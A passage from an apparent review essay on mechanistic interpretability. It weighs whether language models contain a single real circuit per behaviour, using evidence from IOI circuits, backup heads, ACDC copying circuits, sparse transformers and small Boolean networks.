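| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
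| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | 7 in all | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are gone |

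When every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56). However, this test leaves all the MLP blocks in place, and the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is removed.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads pass to one another. They replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with what those heads output on sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. So these heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than the name itself. If this account is right, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should make the model choose the wrong name more often. With the extra "Mary", the model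 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

All this is good evidence that the heads do roughly what their names suggest, but it doesn't make these 26 heads the only candidate. Wang and colleagues compared them with a smaller circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger one missed by 0.46, so the smaller one is better on faithfulness and size alone. They prefer the larger one for its completeness. When they removed the same heads from a circuit and from the full model, the larger circuit usually matched the model more closely. But when they searched for the removals that would most separate circuit from model, both circuits did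 badly, with a gap of up to 3.09 for the larger.

A defender of the one-circuit view can reply that the 26 heads are an early approximation of the real circuit. That is reasonable for a first attempt from 2022, and some newer methods try to reduce the variation between searches or certify their results. But the reply is convincing only if later attempts converge on one circuit.

### Redundancy and spare parts

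Redundancy looks like a problem for this view. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Defenders of the view usually answer that a circuit includes its backup components. In the two-edge network described earlier, the circuit would be both edges, so a search that returned only one would have found half of it.

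Backups also appear in larger models than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they called the hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but Chinchilla's training didn't use it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the effect may be an instance of universality.

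If spares belong to the circuit, a search has to find them, and most searches are bad at it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when one tests components singly in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each candidate $u$ twice, once with a chosen set $S$ of main components present and once with $S$ removed:

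$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u),$$

where $\delta z$ is the change in the logits when $u$ is ablated and $\mathcal{E}$ measures its size. In the two-edge network, ablating $b$ has no effect while $a$ is present and a full effect once $a$ is gone, so $b$ stands out at once.

On the IOI task, with the three name movers as $S$, this score ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score and 50% for chance. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the 94% figure fell to about 40%, so the backups seem to be specific to the name movers. Adding the heads the score selected to an incomplete circuit cut the incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. This is probably the clearest case in which a better tool has filled a gap in a known circuit. But someone still has to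 supply the main components, and the class of "known" backups was itself defined by a cut-off: it consists of the eight heads that had the largest direct effect after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that these components are spares at all. They vary the strength of a signal by degrees instead of removing it. At a dose $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its normal value, at $-1$ it has its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For most of the downstream components they tested, the contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

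$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A steady negative slope means that the component counteracts the signal all the time, and that ablating the signal removes this effect. A component that switched on only when the signal failed would give a flat line and then a rise. Of 81 components in four chat models that judged statements true or false, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. In the IOI circuit, the method could be applied to ten heads. Seven fit the law, all with negative slopes.

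The two accounts are less opposed than they look. A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 at the halfway point, so it would seem dormant even though its response never changed. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the one-circuit view gains some support, because ablation doesn't create a different circuit. But the circuit's boundary also becomes harder to draw. Any component with a nonzero slope arguably belongs, and slopes vary continuously in size, so the analyst again needs a threshold.

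### The same algorithm in different heads

Finding the same circuits repeatedly would suggest that they aren't artifacts of the search. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for such recurrence in Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. They studied four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

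Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while performance on the task held steady. To see whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the model's IOI circuit at the end of training and scored each of its steps at earlier points. The score is the effect of ablating the heads thought to perform a step, divided by the effect of ablating every component that could have performed it. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no sudden shifts when heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

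The circuits differed in some details. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. The Pythia counterparts of GPT-2's negative name movers helped with the task by lowering the score of the wrong name. Changing the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights, seems to produce similar differences. *Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of how models handle ambiguous words, found that copies of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different seeds improved along much the same path but had their key heads in different layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) treats the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved.

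Tigges and colleagues found a recurring mechanism, which is weaker evidence for one real circuit than a recurring subgraph would be. Each snapshot might still have exactly one circuit, but they didn't test this, since they used one search method with one faithfulness target throughout. With a score of 50%, other components could also be responsible for much of the behaviour. They studied the algorithm on a single task that small models can learn, and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

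### One circuit for how many inputs?

Sun connects the stability of a circuit across inputs with generalisation. A model that has learned addition should add numbers of any length in the same way, and so with the same circuit. Sun split two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number (one to eight), computed a soft circuit for each in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and correlated the circuits' edge rankings. At a cut-off of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families. Subtasks with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. So the model doesn't seem to treat addition as commutative, in its circuits or in its answers.

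This suggests that a model has one circuit for a task to the extent that it has learned one general procedure, which makes the one-circuit view more precise. But the number of families depends on the cut-off, from one at 0.4 to 64 near 1. A plot that uses no cut-off shows groups similar to the five families, which is some reassurance, but choosing the cut-off is similar to choosing the resolution parameter in community detection. Sun varied the inputs but not the search method, so the result can't show whether another method would find the same families.

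*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives more reason to doubt this view. It compares circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and finds that a circuit from one variant often fails on the other. Edge overlap was only a little lower for pairs that failed in both directions (a median of 0.45) than for pairs that worked in both (0.54). A defender can reply that the failed pairs were two behaviours under one name, and sometimes that must be right. But if researchers may split a behaviour whenever its circuits differ, "one behaviour, one circuit" becomes true by definition. It is a claim about networks only if there is a way to count behaviours that doesn't depend on the circuits.

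### Networks with a planted circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary model, so researchers have built models whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, which then runs the program by construction. However, most of the weights are zero, and the model looks little like a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic models trained to implement known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit.

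Their training method assigns each variable of the program to a component of the transformer. It applies the same interchange ablation to a variable and to its assigned component, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. It also penalises any change in the output caused by ablating an unassigned component.

On 16 of these models, ACDC recovered the planted edges significantly better than plain edge attribution patching, and about as well as the version with integrated gradients. Syed and colleagues had ranked attribution patching above ACDC, using circuits found by hand as the reference. Because the planted edges are known, the poor result for attribution patching here is an error rather than an equally good alternative. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gradients in their models were too small for the method. So at least some disagreement between methods comes from immature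 tools.

But recovering a planted circuit shows only that a method can find a circuit where one exists, not that ordinary training produces one. The benchmark itself gives some reason to doubt that it does. When Gupta and colleagues left out the second penalty, the assigned components still matched the program perfectly, but other components also affected the output. Even when training aimed at a particular circuit, the computation spread beyond it without the penalty, and ordinary training includes no such penalty. The choice of ablation also mattered, since only the planted components had an effect under mean ablation, but others did too under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

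### Networks trained to be sparse

Models can also be trained to make their circuits easier to find, without choosing the circuits in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, using single neurons and channels as nodes and single weights as edges. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

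One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. Keeping only the circuit preserves performance, and removing it from the full network severely impairs performance. Passing both tests matters for uniqueness because, if the rest of the network can't do the task, a second circuit made entirely of other parts is unlikely, although one that shares some parts remains possible.

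Another circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The prediction held both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

These circuits are the best existing examples of what the one-circuit view describes, but the sparse models that contain them need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity also means worse predictions. Gao and colleagues could not yet scale the sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. In the circuits for more complicated tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that one can explain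 many individual weights in such models, but not in dense ones.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. So the dense model carries the same information at a corresponding point, but it could compute and use that information through many more connections.

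Gao and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, with many features packed into the same neurons. If so, each behaviour could have a small, definite circuit that we can't see by looking at heads and neurons, though some researchers argue that neurons are the natural units. Alternatively, sparse training may create tidy circuits that dense training never forms. We would expect the sixteenfold difference in circuit size in either case.

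## The view that many circuits express one mechanism

When searches return different circuits, one can also conclude that none is wrong. On this view, the network has one mechanism for the behaviour, many subgraphs are enough to run it, and each search finds one of them. The subgraphs form an equivalence class, a set whose members count as the same for some purpose, as 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. Searches should agree on the computation, but even better tools wouldn't make them agree on a subgraph, because there is no single right one.

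The ring of cliques illustrates this, since its best partitions differed but all kept the cliques whole. The most detailed evidence that circuits follow a similar pattern comes from Makou and colleagues, who changed the words in a task but not the task itself.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The task is literal copying. If a prompt contains "lamp river coin tent moss salt", then ten unrelated words, then "lamp river coin tent moss", the model should continue with "salt". All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the four bands in proportion to frequency. Makou and colleagues matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words, so that the bands would differ in little besides frequency. The corrupted prompt replaced the second "lamp river coin tent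 moss" with other words from the same band, so the model had nothing to match.

They used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and each of the five conditions, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's threshold on the control condition and kept it for the other four, so the threshold can't explain differences between bands.

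The circuits passed the usual tests. In the four larger models, each kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and all 75 outperformed 100 random subgraphs of the same size. With the circuit's edges ablated, the rest of the model got every test prompt wrong in 69 cases and one of 225 right in the other six. This limits how different the alternatives can be, because a model with a second working circuit that shared no edges with the first should presumably have kept working after the first was ablated.

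The circuits nevertheless differed a good deal:

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Gap | Edges common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 65.5% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 | 37.8% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 | 24.3% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 24.4% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 | 15.4% |

The last column is a share of the average circuit: 268 of 409 edges in the smallest model and 350 of 2,277 in the largest. (Some of the decline is to be expected, because circuits in larger models take up less of the graph and so overlap less by chance.)

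Judged by structure alone, the models appear to have special circuitry for rare words. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped significantly more than circuits from different bands. Rare words also produced bigger circuits in the four larger models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two lower bands were correct on 92.1% of the prompts with frequent words, while circuits from the two higher bands were correct on only 71.7% of the prompts with rare words.

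Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in what they compute. They point out that the gaps in overlap are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. They attribute the uneven transfer to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

### Transfer efficiency

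To test whether the extra edges were specialised, Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, the edges that all five conditions share. They added the edges specific to one condition $b$ and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition, $\Delta_b$, and on each other condition $b'$, $\Delta_{b \to b'}$. Transfer efficiency is the average gain elsewhere divided by the gain at home:

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b} .$$

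Suppose the core alone gets 12% of prompts right, and adding the edges specific to rare words raises this to 87% on rare words, a gain of 75 percentage points. If the gains on the other four conditions are 73, 72, 74 and 73 points, their average is 73 and the transfer efficiency is 73/75, or 97%. The edges would then help with any words. If the other gains averaged 15 points, the efficiency would be 20%, and it would make sense to say the edges are for rare words.

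The measured values were 81.4% in the smallest model and between 92.6% and 97.0% in the others. In the largest model, the average gain was 0.756 in the home condition and 0.733 in other conditions, while the same number of random edges added 0.010. Only 1–2% of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three draws, compared with 57–82% of the core edges. So most of the apparent circuitry for rare words probably came from small accidents in the search.

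A home advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained and was statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to interchange ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. This is weak evidence for the three largest models, where the gains under zero ablation are at most 0.004, too small to compare. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant, but in the largest model the gains were 0.141 at home and 0.093 elsewhere, an efficiency of only 66%, so there may still be a small amount of real specialisation.

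In every model, the gain in the home condition equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. This is puzzling because when Makou and colleagues broke that difference down by how many conditions share an edge, the condition-specific edges accounted for almost none of it. Two separate sets of edges may each be able to complete the core, which would be large-scale redundancy. Or the test may have added more than the edges found in a single condition. The circuits transfer well in either case, but only the first explanation would show that the condition-specific edges can complete the core without the others.

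### What the circuits have in common

The universal core alone doesn't explain the behaviour. It reaches 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement and kept every edge found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

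They also examined what the core does. Earlier research had described how transformers copy: one head records which token came before each position, and a later induction head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Heads of both kinds were over-represented in the universal core, which in the largest model included all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern. This is important for the view because it means the shared mechanism can be described in its own terms, not only as the overlap between circuits.

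The majority rule works like consensus clustering with a cut-off of three in five. A defender of the one-circuit view could say that the majority core is the real circuit and the rest is noise. The two views are hard to distinguish on this evidence. To support the one-circuit view, repeated studies would have to find the same core, whereas the many-circuits view requires only that each core perform the same copying steps.

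Repeated searches within a band are perhaps the clearest support for the many-circuits view. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three draws, yet a circuit from one draw did as well on another draw's prompts as on its own. The ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017 across models. (Equal accuracy doesn't mean that circuits get the same prompts right, and often they don't.)

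Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG, which selected quite different edges from ACDC (an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60), and again found no consistent home advantage. But in the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at ACDC's circuit size, and they needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of it. So the comparison supports the claim that the circuits aren't specialised by frequency, but it doesn't provide two equally good circuits from different methods.

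### Would the tests notice a second mechanism?

The transfer test checks whether a circuit found with some words also works with others. High transfer is evidence against specialisation by frequency, but it doesn't establish that there is only one mechanism, because two quite different methods of copying would both pass if each worked for all words.

Interchange interventions test the internal signals more directly. Makou and colleagues ran a model on two prompts from different bands, copied the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did at least 94% of the time. The rate differed by at most 0.004 from the rate for swaps within a band. However, swapping never worked in the first three layers, and the reported rates come from the layer where it worked best, which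 was in the last fifth of every model. By then the stream may already hold the chosen answer, which would carry over however the model had found it. The result shows that the models store the copied word in the same form for rare and frequent words, but it shows less about the steps that led to it.

As a positive control, Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. These six models therefore used different parts for the two rules.

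The same search and comparison then gave very different results from those on the frequency bands:

| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy, or accuracy ratio between draws | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Circuit size alone would produce an overlap of 0.141 between the rules. Transfer efficiency was about −6%, so edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The result held in all six models by criteria that Makou and colleagues had set in advance, which is good evidence that their method can detect separate mechanisms. But the two rules give different answers to the same query, and one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, so the control doesn't test the harder case of two mechanisms that give the same answers by different steps.

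### A second task

Makou and colleagues repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement. Each model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Both nouns came from frequency bands, as before, and the five models again gave 75 circuits.

Transfer efficiency across the three length-matched bands ranged from 94% to 99%. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy. Only the 410-million-parameter model had a significant home advantage (0.019).

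Some of the structural pattern did not replicate. Rare words no longer gave consistently larger circuits, and the uneven transfer reversed direction in four of the five models. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from one band, so there was little apparent specialization to explain. The replication supports the claim that different subgraphs can do the same job, but it is a weaker test of phantom specialization than copying was.

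### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Researchers may find many circuits or only one, depending on the level at which they evaluate them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a node with a selected edge.

Suppose three heads have ten outgoing edges each, and a search selects one edge from each head. The circuit has three edges at edge level and 30 at source level. If a second search selects a different edge from each head, the two circuits share no edges at edge level but are identical at source level. Any difference in how well the two sets of three edges work would also disappear at source level.

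Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the universal core. Its accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level, depending on the model, and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where the core got about 12% of prompts right at edge level and about 97% at source level. A high source-level score can therefore come mostly from edges the search never selected. Scores for published circuits may not be inflated by the same amount, because the core is an incomplete circuit.

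Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, which seems right for claims about particular edges. Someone who claims only that certain heads matter could reasonably keep all the edges leaving those heads, but should then describe the result as a set of heads.

### What the experiments could have missed

The transfer test had limited statistical power. It had an 80% chance of detecting a home advantage only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. These thresholds are approximate because the 15 comparisons per model share circuits and prompts.

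ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once. Two bands could therefore use the same edge at different positions, and a transferred circuit would keep it at both. When Makou and colleagues estimated each edge's importance separately at each position, the bands differed slightly but reliably. The similarity between these importance profiles was 0.981 to 0.995 within a band and 0.978 to 0.990 between bands. They did not test whether these differences affect what a circuit can do.

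They also didn't look at the features inside a component. Shared edges don't prove a shared mechanism, because one head can carry several signals, so a shared edge might carry different information in different circuits. Other researchers have reported this for IOI, where a name mover head kept its role but carried different signals under different prompt templates.

Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC is unstable and that functionally equivalent subgraphs exist. They don't claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. Showing that would require ablating several circuits in combination.

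### Defining "the same mechanism"

All of this relies on an intuitive idea of when two computations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) try to make that idea precise in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat an interpretation as a simple causal model, made up of a few variables and rules for computing each from the others. The model has to match the circuit both when it runs normally and when someone intervenes on it. An implementation is any set of computations in a network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

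Exact equivalence is too strict for real networks, so Sun and Toneva use a distance. If $\mathcal{I}(A)$ is the set of implementations of interpretation $A$, then

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\mathcal{I}(A_1), \mathcal{I}(A_2)\big),$$

and the interpretations are approximately equivalent if this is less than some $\varepsilon$. The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ is the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. For the sets of numbers {0, 1} and {0, 1.2} it is 0.2. This suits the many-circuits view well, because it compares whole families of implementations and doesn't depend on which one a search happens to find.

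Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some. It makes variants of each model by changing components that don't seem to matter for the task. Then it asks whether a variant of the first model has internal representations closer to another variant of the first model than to a variant of the second, and asks the same with the models swapped. A "closer" answer counts as 1. If the total over $n$ rounds is $s$, the score is

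$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right| .$$

When two models share an interpretation, their variants should be hard to tell apart, so the answer to each question should be "closer" about half the time. Over ten rounds, 6 such answers to one question and 5 to the other give $s = 11$ and a score of 0.9. If a model's own variants are always closer, then $s = 20$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the duplicate-finding ones. On the IOI task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between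 the two, which agrees with earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

The IOI result is harder to interpret than the first. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and architecture, so their representations might differ even if they used the same mechanism. Absolute scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 against a part-of-speech naming task, higher than the average among the sorting programs. Congruity also relies on the assumption that changing an unimportant component leaves the mechanism intact. The many-circuits view needs evidence for that assumption, particularly in models where backup heads take over after an ablation.

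Sun and Toneva also prove when similar representations imply similar interpretations. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ measure how badly a linear map translates one model's representations into the other's, and let $e$ collect the approximation errors and the difference between the models' outputs. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{\mathrm{Lip} + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + e .$$

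Here $\mathrm{Lip}$ limits how much a change in a circuit can change its representation, $\omega$ is what the representations miss about the circuits, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. The left side means that very different representations imply different interpretations. The right side means that similar representations imply similar interpretations when $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small, but are weak evidence of this when one mechanism has implementations that are far apart.

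### Can the view be refuted?

The definition works only if one fixes the level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two models with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent, because one can always describe both as the same single step from input to output. "Many circuits, one mechanism" would then be true of any set of accurate circuits, and we would learn nothing from it about how those circuits work.

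*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks use to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face. Both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm then multiplies the inputs, while the Pizza algorithm averages the two points and needs only absolute values. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Both papers could be right, in which case the number of mechanisms depends on how much detail the description includes.

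A match between a network and an algorithm can also be an artifact of the map used to find the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They matched randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing, to an IOI algorithm with 100% accuracy on interchange interventions. Restricting the maps, for instance to linear ones, avoids the problem but requires assuming that networks encode information that way. The swaps between frequency bands are less vulnerable to this problem because Makou and colleagues copied the activations directly and fitted no map.

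Computer scientists have had the same trouble with programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but says that whether two programs belong together is "really a subjective decision". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no suitable equivalence relation on programs exists. Approximate sameness has a further problem, because it isn't transitive. If the tolerance is 0.15 and circuit B is 0.1 from both A and C, then B matches both, but A and C may be 0.2 apart and so not match each other. Circuits that are only roughly interchangeable therefore need not form an equivalence class.

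In the form that Makou and colleagues tested, the view still makes a prediction that could have failed, which is that circuits from different bands should work about equally well on one another's words. The two-rule control shows what such a failure looks like. There is also evidence against applying the view to every task. Research on 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task found that the circuits often fail on each other's prompts.

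This view is harder to apply when a result is less clear. Makou and colleagues found that the models settle on rare words later (78–90% of the way through their layers) than on frequent words (61–72%). The gap grows with model size, and its cause is unknown. They treat it as a difference in timing within one mechanism, but it could also mean that rare words need extra steps, and so a partly different mechanism. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to specify beforehand which steps define the mechanism, then check whether rare words require any others.

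## The view that no single circuit is privileged

Some researchers think that many subgraphs meet every usual standard for a good circuit, that these subgraphs may work in different ways, and that nothing in the network marks one of them as the real explanation. They disagree with both the defenders of one real circuit and the defenders of many circuits with one mechanism, who expect a search to lead to something unique. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits found by searches meaningful and causally relevant, but treat each as one valid realisation of the task among many.

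The evidence comes from tiny networks, where researchers can list every possible explanation, and from GPT-2 small, where they can only search for competing explanations.

### Listing every explanation

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for each parameter. They asked whether the criteria of mechanistic interpretability likewise determine a single explanation of a behaviour. To test this, they trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation.

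"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" distinguishes two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what it computes. In "what-then-where", a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

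XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, is simple enough to work through by hand as an example of how this happens. The example network has inputs $a$ and $b$ and four hidden neurons, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Its output is on when the sum $s = h_1 - h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ exceeds 0.5.

| Neuron | On when | $a,b = 0,0$ | $0,1$ | $1,0$ | $1,1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
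| $h_1$ | at least one input is on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | both inputs are on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | only $a$ is on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_4$ | only $b$ is on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum $s$ | | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Six of the 16 possible subsets of the neurons still compute XOR perfectly when the rest are set to zero. The pair $h_1, h_2$ works alone or with either or both of the others, and the pair $h_3, h_4$ works alone or with $h_2$. The two smallest circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms. One checks for "at least one, but not both", and the other for "only the first, or only the second".

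Each circuit also has more than one interpretation. In the circuit $h_1, h_2$, no input turns $h_2$ on while $h_1$ is off. The output rule could therefore be "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" or "$h_1$ differs from $h_2$", since the two disagree only in that case. "On" can also stand for either true or false in each neuron, so that $h_1$ computes either OR or its negation. Two choices for each neuron and two output rules make eight interpretations. An intervention that forces $h_1$ off while $h_2$ is on makes the sum −1, so the output stays off. Only the first rule predicts this, which rules out four of the interpretations. The other four differ only in their labels, so a long list of interpretations may contain few real disagreements.

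The location of an algorithm can be ambiguous too. If a second layer copied $h_1$ and $h_2$ and passed the copies to the output, a researcher could place each variable in either layer, so the same algorithm would fit the network in four ways.

### Network size, training and stricter tests

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks and Boolean tasks, varied the architecture and training to see when equivalent circuits appear. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Such growth can be trivial. If the XOR network above had a fifth neuron with no effect on the output, the number of perfect circuits would double from 6 to 12, because each of the original circuits works with or without that neuron.

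Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. This suggests that sparse training may not make circuits unique, though networks this small may be a poor guide to sparse language models. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits, so the number of perfect circuits doesn't measure how many mechanisms a network has.

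Stricter criteria break some of the ties between circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats a circuit in a small XOR network as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, then transplants the states of each between clean and corrupted runs. Several circuits tied with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. They differed on two further tests, which measured whether the environment could restore the behaviour without the circuit and whether the circuit depended on the environment. One set of neurons did best on both. But circuits that connected those same neurons with different sets of edges all tied again.

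In the four-neuron network, the two smallest circuits fail the first of these environment tests, because removing either pair of neurons leaves the other pair, which can still do the task. These are the circuits that most people would find easiest to understand. The other four of the six perfect circuits pass, so the test doesn't single out one circuit.

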